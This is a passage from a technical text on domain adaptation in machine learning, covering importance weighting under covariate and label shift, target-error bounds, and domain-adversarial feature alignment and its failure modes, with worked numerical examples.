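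Predicting from a gene's DNA sequence how a cell will splice it is an example of causal prediction. In splicing, the cell cuts some pieces out of the gene's RNA copy and joins the rest. The basic mechanism is plausibly much the same across species, while the sequences differ. Here P(y|x) is the mechanism and P(x) is the frequency of the sequences, which are the causes. If the two are independent, a large collection of sequences from a new species, with no record of how its cells splice them, reveals nothing about the mechanism.

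Recognising handwritten digits is anticausal, because a person intends to write a 7 and that intention produces the image. The mechanism is now P(x|y), and the input distribution mixes it with the class frequencies:

P(x) = Σ P(y) P(x|y), summed over the labels y.

P(x) and P(y|x) both depend on P(y) and P(x|y), so P(x) can carry information about P(y|x). If images of each digit form a cluster, for example, unlabelled images show where the gaps between clusters are, and a good decision boundary probably runs through those gaps.

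The earlier medical test, positive for 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy people, is anticausal too, since illness causes the test result. Here the inputs alone give some information about the labels at a new hospital. If 23% of its patients test positive, the prevalence there must be 5%, because 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 95% = 23%.

This calculation assumes that the signal works the same way at the new hospital. Suppose instead that half the patients are ill and the signal is reversed, so that it is positive for 20% of ill people and 80% of healthy ones. Half the patients then have a positive signal, as they would if it worked normally. Anticausal structure allows inputs to carry information about labels, but does not guarantee that they carry enough. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore require further assumptions for a learner to tell whether P(y) or P(x|y) has changed.

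Ha and Chen give this argument as a reason for restricting their theory of few-shot adaptation to anticausal problems. One of their examples is estimating a chemical concentration from near-infrared measurements, where the concentration determines the spectrum. A change in how concentrations produce spectra alters P(x), the distribution of spectra, so unlabelled target spectra can help identify the change.

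The causal direction is not always clear. Pneumonia causes shadows on an X-ray, which makes diagnosis anticausal. But Zech and colleagues took their labels from reports that radiologists wrote after looking at the images, so the image is also a cause of the recorded label. Ha and Chen show that data from a single domain may not settle the direction either, because a causal and an anticausal model can fit the data equally well when the relationship is linear and the variables are normally distributed. The two models make different predictions when part of the process changes.

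In many problems, some inputs are causes of the label and others are effects of it. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) considers covariate shift in this setting. If the label is a disease, for example, age might be a cause and a cough an effect. Even without diagnoses, unusually frequent coughing among older patients in the target is evidence about how the risk of disease depends on age. The patients' ages alone would not provide this evidence.

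The causal argument has less formal support than the impossibility theorems. Schölkopf and colleagues found support for it in a meta-analysis of three earlier studies, but they proved no theorems and ran no new experiments. The independence of mechanism and input is an assumption about nature that can fail. For example, if doctors give a drug mainly to the patients it helps most, how often they give it reveals something about how well it works.

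### Models that cannot be right everywhere

Unlabelled target inputs can show where a model needs to be accurate without revealing anything new about the labelling rule. Ha and Chen conclude that in causal prediction, unlabelled target data are uninformative for adaptation. This is compatible with Ben-David and Urner's result, in which target inputs help even though the labelling rule never changes.

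Suppose patients need urgent care if their temperature is very low or very high, but the model can use only one cut-off. In the source, a third of patients have a low temperature, a third normal and a third high. The source labels show the correct answer for all three groups, but any single cut-off gets at least one group wrong. In the target, half the patients have a normal temperature, and the other half either all have a low temperature or all have a high one.

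If the other half are high, a cut-off between normal and high makes no errors. If they are low, the cut-off belongs between low and normal. Without target data the learner must guess, and a wrong guess gives an error of at least 50%. One unlabelled reading outside the normal range shows which cut-off to use. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* gives a version of this example with linear classifiers, in which no amount of labelled source data can replace the target inputs.

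A model class is misspecified if it doesn't contain the true relationship between inputs and labels, as with the single cut-off. The best model in the class then depends on which inputs are common. Ordinary maximum likelihood picks the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, state that this method is no longer consistent under covariate shift, meaning that it doesn't converge to the right answer as the data grow. They recommend weighting each source example by the ratio of its target density to its source density.

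That statement holds only for misspecified models. With two cut-offs instead of one, the temperature model can be right about all three groups. Source data are enough to place both cut-offs, and the resulting model works on either target. Ge and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in 2024. Weill and Wang (2026) summarise it in *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* as showing that ordinary maximum likelihood on the source is asymptotically efficient for the target if a parametric model is well specified. In that case, adaptation adds nothing when there is enough data.

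Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives the rate. With n source examples, the fitted model's expected target loss exceeds that of the true model by at most the order of

Tr(Iₜ Iₛ⁻¹) / n.

Iₛ and Iₜ are the Fisher information matrices of the two domains, which measure how precisely an example from each domain determines the parameters. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In the model y = βx + noise, whose only unknown parameter is β, the Fisher information is proportional to the average of x². If target inputs are typically three times as large as source inputs, Iₜ/Iₛ is 9, so the excess loss is about nine times as high on the target as on the source. Unlabelled inputs let the learner estimate this ratio, but they don't change the best estimate of β.

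The theorem also requires the source data to determine the parameters. A class that contains both the shape rule and the colour rule is well specified, since one of them is true. But the source data cannot distinguish the two rules, so they contain no Fisher information about some combination of parameters, and the bound does not apply. A good fit to the source is also weak evidence that a model is well specified, because the model may still fail on inputs that are rare in the source and common in the target.

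Even a well-specified model may need adaptation when data are limited. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that the learned prediction rule may need to change even if P(y|x) is stable, because learning from finite data may favour simple functions that fit well only where source inputs are common. Weill and Wang study this problem in kernel models, which are flexible enough to need a complexity penalty to avoid fitting noise. A penalty that works well on the source may be wrong for a target whose inputs are concentrated where source data are scarce.

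One method uses unlabelled target inputs to choose a model's penalty. It trains several candidate models with different penalties on half the source data, and trains a separate model on the other half to predict the missing target labels. It then selects the candidate whose predictions best fit those pseudo-labels. The supporting theory covers covariate shift in which the source includes every region where target inputs occur. If P(y|x) changes, the pseudo-labels can be wrong in the same way as the candidates, and the learner cannot detect this from unlabelled target inputs.

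## Reweighting the source when inputs or class frequencies change

If the source and target differ only in how often inputs or classes occur, labelled source examples can replace labelled target ones. The learner has to weight each source example according to how common similar examples are in the target.

### Weights for covariate shift

Let L(x) be a model's expected loss on the input x, averaged over the labels that x may have. Under covariate shift, P(y|x) is the same in both domains, so L(x) is too. The target error is then

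eₜ(h) = Σ Pₜ(x) L(x) = Σ Pₛ(x) × w(x) × L(x), where w(x) = Pₜ(x) / Pₛ(x),

and the sums run over all inputs. The last expression is an average over the source, with each input weighted by the ratio of its target probability to its source probability. For continuous inputs, densities take the place of probabilities. Importance-weighted training therefore minimises

(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

over the labelled source examples.

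In the earlier temperature example, low, normal and high temperatures each made up a third of the source. If the target is half normal and half high, the weights are 0 for low temperatures and 1.5 for the other two groups. Weighted training therefore ignores the low temperatures and puts its single cut-off between normal and high.

Densities are hard to estimate for inputs such as images, but the learner needs only their ratio, and a classifier that tells the domains apart can supply it. The learner pools nₛ source inputs with nₜ target inputs and trains the classifier to output c(x), the probability that x came from the target. By Bayes' rule,

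c(x) / (1 − c(x)) = nₜ Pₜ(x) / (nₛ Pₛ(x)),

so w(x) = (nₛ / nₜ) × c(x) / (1 − c(x)).

With equal numbers from each domain, a source input with c(x) = 0.8 has a weight of 4, and one with c(x) = 0.2 has a weight of 0.25. The formula is exact only if c(x) is the true probability. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, object that nothing guarantees the estimated weights are correct. Small errors in c(x) matter most when it is close to 1, where 0.98 gives a weight of 49 and 0.99 gives 99.

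The source must also cover the target, meaning that every input that can occur in the target can occur in the source. In the original coloured-shapes example, red circles and blue squares each make up half the source and a quarter of the target, so both have a weight of one half. No weights can make up for the missing red squares and blue circles, but the average weight shows that something is missing. It equals the share of the target that the source covers, which is one half here and would be 1 with full coverage. Ben-David and colleagues' example of harmful reweighting also relied on poor coverage.

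Coverage can be poor even when two domains look similar to a person. Zech and colleagues' network could identify which of two hospitals an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. A domain classifier that accurate would give almost every source image a weight near 0, and the few source images it mistook for target images would dominate training.

### What large weights cost

Even with correct weights and full coverage, a few heavily weighted examples can make the weighted average unreliable. The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average:

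effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

Suppose 10% of 1,000 source patients are over 65, compared with half of the target patients. Each older patient has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each younger one a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,778, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 2,778 ≈ 360. If only 1% of the source patients are over 65, ten people have a weight of 50 each and account for half of the total weight, and the effective sample size is about 40.

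The formula is only a guide because it treats the loss as equally variable for all inputs, but it shows why Lipton and colleagues suggest that a learner may prefer ordinary training, which is biased, to weighted training, which is unbiased but may vary widely from sample to sample. Capping the largest weights is a compromise that accepts some bias for more stable results.

### Class frequencies from a classifier's predictions

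Under label shift, P(x|y) is the same in both domains and cancels out of the ratio:

Pₜ(x, y) / Pₛ(x, y) = Pₜ(y) / Pₛ(y) = w(y).

The learner needs only one weight per class, but it has no target labels to count. Lipton and colleagues estimate the class frequencies from the predictions of a classifier trained on the source. Since the inputs within each class look the same in both domains, the classifier makes the same kinds of mistake on them at the same rates. The share of target inputs for which it predicts class i is therefore

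Pₜ(ŷ = i) = Σ Pₛ(ŷ = i | y = j) × Pₜ(y = j), summed over the classes j,

where ŷ is the predicted class. The classifier's confusion matrix, a table of how often it predicts each class for examples of each true class, supplies the first factor. The learner estimates it from labelled source examples held out of training, and counts the predictions on the target. It can then solve the equations for the target class frequencies.

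Suppose half of the source patients are ill. The classifier flags 90% of ill patients (its true-positive rate) and 20% of healthy ones (its false-positive rate), and it flags 34% of target patients. If π is the target prevalence,

0.34 = 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π), so π = (0.34 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 20%.

Out of 100 target patients, the classifier flags 18 of the 20 who are ill and 16 of the 80 who are healthy. Counting the flagged patients would give a prevalence of 34%, which is 14 percentage points too high.

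The class weights are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for ill patients and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for healthy ones. The learner can retrain with these weights, or keep the classifier and adjust its probabilities:

adjusted probability of class j = w(j) p(j) / Σ w(k) p(k), summed over the classes k.

For a patient whose probability of illness was 0.60 in the source, the adjusted probability is 0.6 × 0.4 / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1.6) = 0.27, so the most likely diagnosis changes from ill to healthy.

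The classifier need not be accurate or give well-calibrated probabilities, but the equations must have a single solution. With two classes, this means the true-positive and false-positive rates must differ. Every class in the target must also appear in the source. If the rates are close, small errors in the data become large errors in the estimate. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) points out this danger when using the same method for class frequencies that keep changing. In the example above, an error of one percentage point in the share of flagged patients shifts the estimated prevalence by 1.4 points. If the rates were 0.55 and 0.45, the same error would shift the estimate by 10 points.

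Lipton and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the squared error of the estimated weights is at most of the order

(1/σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m),

for n labelled source examples, m target inputs and k classes. Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared class weights, and σ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, which is 0 if the classifier cannot tell some of the classes apart. The number of measurements per input does not appear in the bound, because the method reduces each input to a single predicted class.

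The same predictions can show whether class frequencies have changed. Under label shift, if the confusion matrix is invertible, class frequencies are the same in both domains exactly when the frequencies of the predicted classes are the same. In experiments on handwritten digits, Lipton and colleagues removed half the source examples of one digit. A test on the classifier's predictions detected the change more reliably than a standard test on the images.

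A likelihood method uses the classifier's probabilities as well as its predicted classes. Under label shift,

Pₜ(x) = Pₛ(x) × Σ w(y) Pₛ(y|x), summed over the classes y.

The learner chooses the class weights that make the observed target inputs most probable. It can do this with an expectation-maximisation algorithm, which starts with an estimate of the target prevalence, adjusts every patient's probability to match, takes the average as the next estimate, and repeats. Suppose the classifier in the example gives only two probabilities of illness, 0.82 for flagged patients and 0.11 for the rest, both correct for the source. Starting from 50%, the next estimates are 35%, 28% and 25%, and they eventually settle at 20%, the same estimate the confusion matrix gave.

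When probabilities vary between patients, the likelihood method can use information that the predicted classes leave out, but it depends on accurate probabilities. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) cites earlier evidence that the likelihood method does worse than the confusion-matrix method when used naively. More recent work still builds on the confusion matrix, and *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) presents a Bayesian version.

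### When the classifier's error rates change

Now suppose that the target hospital has worse scanners. The true-positive rate there has fallen to 0.6, while the false-positive rate is still 0.2. If the classifier flags 34% of patients, the prevalence is

(0.34 − 0.2) / (0.6 − 0.2) = 35%.

A learner given only the share of flagged patients cannot distinguish this case from the first one, so it will again estimate 20%. Its correction then makes the classifier diagnose illness less often at a hospital where it already misses 40% of cases.

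Some violations of label shift are easier to notice. With the original rates, the share of flagged patients should lie between 20% and 90%. A share of 15% would imply a prevalence of −7%, which points to either sampling error or a failed assumption. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero before training, because mistakes on a class with a negative weight would lower the training loss. The negative estimate is still a sign of one of these two problems, even after the weight is set to zero.

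They also suggest a broader check, in which the source inputs are weighted by the estimated class weights and compared with the target inputs. If the new scanners produce blurred images, the weighted source images will still be sharp, which the comparison can reveal. However, a good match does not prove that label shift holds, as the earlier example of a reversed medical test shows.

### Why weights fade in heavily trained networks

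A simple model that cannot fit all its training data must make some mistakes, and the weights on its training examples influence which ones it gets wrong. Large neural networks can often fit every training example, so they face no such trade-off. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether weighting still matters for such networks. They trained a network to distinguish 5,000 cats from 5,000 dogs in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and varied the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256.

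Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear effect. The effect also faded when 5% of the training images had the wrong label, and when BERT, a pretrained language model, was trained to recognise paraphrases.

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, helps to explain this. It never quite reaches zero, so training continues to increase each example's margin m, the amount by which the network's score favours the correct label. When m is large, the loss is close to e^(−m), and multiplying it by a weight w gives

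w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w)).

A weight of w has the same effect as subtracting ln w from the margin. A weight of 256 subtracts about 5.5, which matters a great deal when the margin is 5 and very little when it is 500.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved a version of this for linear models. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, training approaches the boundary that lies farthest from the nearest examples, whatever the weights. Their bound on the distance from that boundary shrinks in proportion to 1/log t after t training steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the bound. If the classes overlap, the weights affect the final boundary.

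Weights can therefore matter for a long time in practice. BERT usually trains for three or four passes on a new task, but Byrd and Lipton needed more than 100 before the effect of extreme weights settled down. Lipton and colleagues had trained for only 10 passes in their CIFAR-10 experiments on label shift. Stopping early or using L2 regularisation, a penalty on large network parameters, preserves some of the effect, but the strength of the correction then depends on the stopping time or the penalty, which are unrelated to the shift. Discarding examples from one class had a more lasting effect than reducing their weight.

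In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022), Zhai, Dan and colleagues extended the negative result to weights that change during training, including those of Group DRO. They proved that sufficiently wide networks trained with squared loss end up close to the ERM solution if the weights converge to positive values. Regularisation changes this only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. Learning the weights along with the model, as *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes, may not solve the problem either, since Xu and colleagues expect the influence of such weights to fade too.

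Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) replied most directly in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, where they blamed the loss function rather than the network's size. They used a loss that falls more slowly, such as 1/m for a large margin m. A weight of 10 then has the same effect as dividing the margin by 10, however large the margin becomes.

They trained networks on 4,000 images of cats and 400 of dogs until the networks fitted every example, then tested them on equal numbers of each. They ran a similar test on photographs of faces. Weights improved accuracy with the new loss but made little difference with cross-entropy. The new loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to nine percentage points.

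The standard weights were not the best, though. In Wang and colleagues' theory for linear models, the weights should be the cube of the usual ratio, so a 10:1 class imbalance requires weights of 1,000:1. A rival method that rescales the network's scores for each class was also about two points more accurate on cats and dogs after careful tuning, although the difference was within the margin of error. The fading is therefore not inherent to large networks, but the right density ratio alone does not correct it.

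Adjusting a finished network's probabilities avoids the problem, because the correction does not depend on training. But it has little effect if the network is overconfident. With class weights of 0.4 and 1.6, for example, a probability of 0.999 falls only to 0.996.

### Label shift combined with other shifts

Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *RLSbench*, compared 13 methods when both the class frequencies and the inputs within each class change. They took 56 source-target pairs from 14 image, text and tabular datasets, then varied the class frequencies in each target over five levels, from no added shift to severe. Two random draws at each level gave 560 pairs. They trained more than 30,000 models and chose the settings without using target labels.

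Many of the adaptation methods beat source-only training when class frequencies changed little, but often did worse than it under the most severe label shift. Garg and colleagues then added two corrections that work with almost any method. The first balances the classes during training, using true labels for the source and pseudo-labels for the target. The second estimates the target class frequencies from a confusion matrix, penalising weights far from 1, and uses the estimates to adjust the final probabilities.

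The table shows average accuracy on the 11 image datasets over all levels of label shift. Source-only training receives only the second correction.

| Method | Use of target images in training | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | None | 68.9% | 69.0% |
| BN-adapt | Recomputes batch normalisation statistics | 69.7% | 70.9% |
| CDANN | Makes features look alike in both domains | 71.4% | 72.3% |
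| FixMatch | Trains on its own confident predictions | 73.4% | 74.1% |

These averages include many pairs with little label shift. When the shift was large, the corrections often added 2 to 10 percentage points.

Whether adjusting the probabilities helped depended on how much else had changed. For source-only models, the adjustment raised accuracy from 86.8% to 89.1% on detecting toxic comments and from 77.4% to 80.0% on predicting incomes in later years. It lowered accuracy from 50.5% to 48.2% on DomainNet, where models trained on photographs also had to classify paintings, sketches and clip art, and from 53.4% to 52.1% on Visda, where models trained on synthetic images had to classify real ones. A likely reason is that the error rates measured on the source no longer applied, as with the worse scanners.

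Garg and colleagues say the two corrections help on every image dataset, but their detailed results include clear exceptions. On satellite images, for example, the corrections together reduced CDANN's accuracy from 60.8% to 55.2%.

They also found that putting class weights in CDANN's training loss raised its average accuracy on images by only 0.1 points, compared with 0.9 points for the two corrections. They suggest this may be partly because the effect of weights fades in large networks.

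On images, adapting the classifier before estimating class frequencies generally gave better estimates than using the source-only classifier, so adjusting the probabilities helped more. On text, the source-only classifier was as good or slightly better.

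## Bounding target error and aligning the two domains

Reweighting source examples gives a model no information about target inputs that never occur in the source. The model may still predict well on those inputs if the rule it learned from the source also applies to them. One bound on target error holds even when the source doesn't cover the target.

### A bound with three terms

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that every classifier h in a given class satisfies

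eₜ(h) ≤ eₛ(h) + ½D + λ.

Here λ is the joint error and D is the divergence between the two input distributions, both of which appeared in the impossibility theorems. If disₛ(h, h′) is the share of source inputs on which the classifiers h and h′ give different labels, and disₜ(h, h′) the share of target inputs, then

D = 2 max |disₛ(h, h′) − disₜ(h, h′)|,

with the maximum over all pairs of classifiers in the class. D lies between 0 and 2.

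A more familiar measure, total variation, compares the two domains' probabilities for every possible set of inputs. Nobody can estimate it reliably from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it includes differences that do not matter to the classifiers being considered. In the earlier example with odd and even numbers, total variation is at its maximum, although D is tiny.

The proof compares h with h*, the classifier in the class with the lowest sum of source and target error.

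1. If h is wrong on a target input, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. Therefore eₜ(h) ≤ eₜ(h*) + disₜ(h, h*).
2. By the definition of D, disₜ(h, h*) ≤ disₛ(h, h*) + ½D.
3. If h and h* disagree on a source input, at least one of them is wrong. Therefore disₛ(h, h*) ≤ eₛ(h) + eₛ(h*).

Combining the three lines gives eₛ(h) + ½D + eₛ(h*) + eₜ(h*), and the last two terms add up to λ.

Suppose h is wrong on 5% of the source, h* is wrong on 1% of the source and 2% of the target, and D is 0.2. The two classifiers disagree on at most 6% of source inputs, and therefore on at most 16% of target inputs. Since h* is wrong on 2% of the target, h is wrong on at most 18%.

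In the coloured-shapes example, the shape and colour rules agree on all of the source and disagree on half the target, so D is 1 for a class containing only these two rules. Both rules have a source error of 0, and λ is 0 because the shape rule is perfect in both domains. The bound on target error is therefore 50% for either rule, though the actual target error is 50% for the colour rule and 0 for the shape rule.

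### Estimating the divergence with a domain classifier

D depends only on inputs, so unlabelled data are enough to estimate it. The learner trains a domain classifier on equal numbers of source and target inputs, as when estimating weights for covariate shift, and measures its error ε on held-out inputs. The estimate, which Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, call the proxy distance, is

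2(1 − 2ε).

For example, if the domain classifier is wrong 20% of the time in each domain, it assigns 80% of target inputs and 20% of source inputs to the target. These shares differ by 0.6, so the divergence, which is twice the difference, is at least 1.2. The bound adds half the divergence to the source error. For a model with a source error of 5%, the bound on target error is therefore at least 0.65 before adding λ, which is above the 0.5 error expected from random guessing between two classes.

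The bound is "at least" 0.65 because the estimate of D tends to be too low. Training may not find the best domain classifier, and a domain classifier from the original class can only split inputs the way one classifier does, whereas D also covers the more complicated regions where two classifiers disagree. A valid guarantee needs an upper limit on D, but Ben-David and colleagues point out that finding one is computationally intractable even for linear classifiers.

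| Error of the domain classifier | Estimated divergence | Bound with 5% source error, before λ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5% |
| 45% | 0.2 | 15% |
| 40% | 0.4 | 25% |
| 20% | 1.2 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 1.996 | 105% (uninformative) |

The last row matches the accuracy with which Zech and colleagues' network distinguished X-rays from two hospitals. A pneumonia model may still work at the second hospital when the bound is above 100%, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

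Limited data add another term. With m unlabelled inputs from each domain and a class of VC dimension d, the bound holds with probability 1 − δ if the learner adds

4√((2d log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m)

to half the divergence measured on the samples. Ben-David and colleagues classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative using linear classifiers with a VC dimension of 1,601. With 5,000 unlabelled reviews from each domain, the formula gives an extra term of nearly 10, far too large for a meaningful guarantee. They left the term out on the grounds that their unlabelled samples were large, and used the estimated divergence to compare sources rather than to calculate a guarantee. It was useful for that. With clothing reviews as the target, more distant product types produced higher target errors, even though the estimated distance alone was well above one half for books and DVDs.

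### Why the joint error stays unknown

The joint error λ depends on how well some classifier does on the target, so the learner cannot estimate it without target labels. Ben-David and colleagues note that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate it accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. They treated λ as negligible for product reviews, reasoning that a classifier that recognises positive and negative words should work for every type of product.

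That is a judgement about the task, and unlabelled inputs cannot confirm it. In the example with odd and even numbers, λ could be 0 or 1 and the learner would see the same data.

Versions of the bound for other kinds of model have the same problem. *Concept-Based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) deals with models that first predict human-readable concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predict the label from those concepts. Its bound adds a term for errors in predicting the concepts on the source domain, but still includes a joint error.

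### Domain-adversarial training

The learner can't change D when the inputs are fixed. But a neural network predicts from features it computes from each input, and the bound also applies to those features. If the network learns features that have the same distribution in both domains, D becomes small. For example, a network that ignores the metal token in the corner of an X-ray makes the hospitals harder to tell apart without losing any signs of pneumonia.

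Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, turned this idea into a training method, which Ganin and colleagues developed further under the name domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN). The network has three parts:

- a feature extractor, which turns inputs into features;
- a label predictor, which predicts the class from the features;
- a domain classifier, which predicts from the same features whether an input came from the source or the target.

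The training objective is

E = Lₗ − κ × L_d.

Lₗ is the average label loss on the source. L_d is the domain classifier's average loss on the source plus its average loss on the target. The constant κ sets how much alignment matters. Training looks for a feature extractor and label predictor that make E small, and for a domain classifier that makes E large by making L_d small. Each training step goes as follows:

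1. The network computes features for a batch of labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs.
2. The label predictor classifies the source examples, and the domain classifier guesses the domain of every example.
3. Gradient descent updates the label predictor to reduce the label loss and the domain classifier to reduce the domain loss.
4. It updates the feature extractor to reduce the label loss and increase the domain loss.

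With a learning rate of μ, the last update for a parameter θ of the feature extractor is

θ ← θ − μ × (∂Lₗ/∂θ − κ × ∂L_d/∂θ).

Suppose the label loss has a gradient of −0.3 with respect to θ and the domain loss has a gradient of −0.5, so increasing θ would reduce both. With κ at 0.1, the combined gradient is −0.3 + 0.05 = −0.25, and θ increases. With κ at 1, it is −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2, and θ decreases, which loses some accuracy on the source but makes the domains harder to distinguish.

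Ordinary training software reduces every loss, so Ganin and Lempitsky placed a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. The layer passes features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradients travelling back through it by −κ. Standard gradient descent can then train the feature extractor to increase the domain classifier's loss while training the domain classifier to reduce it, and can train the label classifier at the same time.

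Ganin and colleagues tried the method on two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. The target was 300 unlabelled points from the same pattern, rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units separated the source classes but misclassified part of the target. With domain-adversarial training, the same network classified every point in both domains correctly. The example suits the method because the two classes are equally common in each domain, and a moderate rotation leaves most points near others of their own class.

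A domain classifier may fail to tell the two domains apart because the features are well aligned or because the classifier is too weak. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore recommend a classifier flexible enough to represent any disagreement between two label predictors. However, more flexibility can increase sampling error. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) analyses a method that combines a domain classifier with contrastive learning, which trains a network to give related inputs similar features. In its error bound, the sampling error of the alignment term depends on the combined complexity of the feature extractor and the domain classifier. A separate assumption links success at this training to low error on the final task.

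### Matching moments and transporting features

Moment matching compares summary statistics of the features instead of training a domain classifier. The simplest version penalises the distance between the average features of the source and target, so it misses differences that leave the averages unchanged. For example, if a feature is equally often −1 and 1 in the source, and equally often −3 and 3 in the target, its average is 0 in both. CORAL, which the DomainBed comparison included, would detect this difference because it also compares variances and covariances.

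Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) extends the comparison further. It expands each feature vector z into a much longer vector φ(z), and measures

‖average of φ(z) on the source − average of φ(z) on the target‖.

If φ(z) includes z², the averages of z² in the example above are 1 and 9. A kernel function lets the learner compute this distance without writing out φ(z), which may have infinitely many entries. With a suitable kernel, the distance is 0 only if the two distributions are identical. *Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* (2026) uses MMD to align both the overall features and the features within each shared class when the domains share only some of their classes.

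Optimal transport measures how far the features of one domain would have to move to match those of the other. A transport plan specifies how much probability to move from each source point to each target point. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance moved under the cheapest plan:

W = min E‖zₛ − zₜ‖, over all plans that turn the source distribution into the target distribution.

The Wasserstein distance helps when the domains don't overlap. If all source features are at 0, a domain classifier separates them perfectly from the target features whether those are all at 1 or all at 100, so the proxy distance is 2 in both cases. The Wasserstein distance is 1 in the first case and 100 in the second, which gives training a clearer signal about whether the domains are getting closer.

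All these methods try to make the overall feature distributions of the two domains equal. *Contrastive Conditional Alignment based on Label Shift Calibration for Imbalanced Domain Adaptation* (2024) observes that the methods assume class frequencies are the same in both domains, and that adaptation can do harm when the frequencies differ (label shift).

### Perfect alignment with the wrong labels

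The last term of the bound, λ, depends on the features, so it can change when alignment changes them. Ganin and Lempitsky wrote it as a constant that does not depend on the classifier, which is correct for fixed features.

In the coloured-shapes example, a network could keep only shape or only colour. Half the inputs are circles in both domains, and half are red in both domains, so either choice aligns the domains perfectly and allows zero source error. Nothing in the training objective therefore favours shape, even though λ and the target error are both 0 if the network keeps shape and both one half if it keeps colour.

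In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) constructed a case where the target error reaches 100%. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 0 in the lower half and label 1 in the upper half. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 in the lower half and label 0 in the upper half. A classifier that predicts 1 between −½ and 1½ makes no errors in either domain, so λ is 0.

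Now suppose the network adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both sets of features are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no domain classifier can tell them apart. However, features above one half have label 1 in the source and label 0 in the target, while those below one half have the opposite labels. Every prediction is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so

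eₛ(h) + eₜ(h) = 1

for every classifier h that uses these features. A classifier with zero source error is wrong on the entire target. The bound still holds, because λ has risen from 0 to 1.

The network could instead have replaced each target input x with 2 − x. The features would again be spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the labels would match those of the source. Both transformations align the domains perfectly and allow zero source error, and the unlabelled target inputs are the same in either case, so the learner needs some other basis for choosing the one that matches the labels.

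Zhao and colleagues also proved an upper bound that replaces λ with the average difference between the two domains' labelling rules. This makes the cause of failure easier to see, but like λ, the difference cannot be measured without target labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the rise in joint error as a basic limit of the adversarial approach, because alignment cannot make the target error small if the best shared classifier is poor.

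### Alignment when class frequencies differ

In the last two examples, each class makes up half of both domains. Class frequencies that differ between the domains create another problem, which no choice of aligned features can avoid.

Suppose 50% of source examples and 90% of target examples are positive. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, any classifier that uses them predicts "positive" equally often in both. Call that share q. The source error is at least |q − 0.5|, because a classifier that predicts the wrong number of positives must make at least that many mistakes. The target error is at least |0.9 − q|. Together they are at least

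|q − 0.5| + |0.9 − q| ≥ 0.4.

A classifier with zero source error predicts 50% positives and has a target error of at least 40%. One that predicts 70% positives has an error of at least 20% in each domain.

The same reasoning applies when alignment is imperfect. If D now measures the divergence of the features, a classifier's share of positive predictions can differ between the domains by at most ½D, provided the class includes a classifier that always gives the same answer. The source and target errors therefore add up to at least 0.4 − ½D. Zero error in both domains requires a D of at least 0.8, so the features must retain enough information for some domain classifier to reach an error of 30%. The correct labels alone provide that much information, because guessing "target" for every positive example and "source" for every negative one is wrong for 50% of the source and 10% of the target,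 an average of 30%.

In *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019) tested these class frequencies on artificial data with two classes. Without adaptation, a network classified 89.4% of target examples correctly. DANN reduced that to 59.1%, just under the argument's 60% limit for perfect alignment and zero source error. When the classes were equally common in both domains, DANN's accuracy exceeded 99%.

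They found a similar pattern on handwritten digits. When the target contained all ten digits, DANN raised accuracy from 66.7% to 78.5% in one direction of transfer. When the target contained only the digits 0 to 4, DANN lowered accuracy from 74.3% to 50.0%. A perfectly aligned network would predict the absent digits half the time, so its accuracy again could not exceed 50%.

Zhao and colleagues proved a more general lower bound using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Let J_Y be the distance between the class frequencies of the two domains and J_Z the distance between their features. If J_Y is at least J_Z, then

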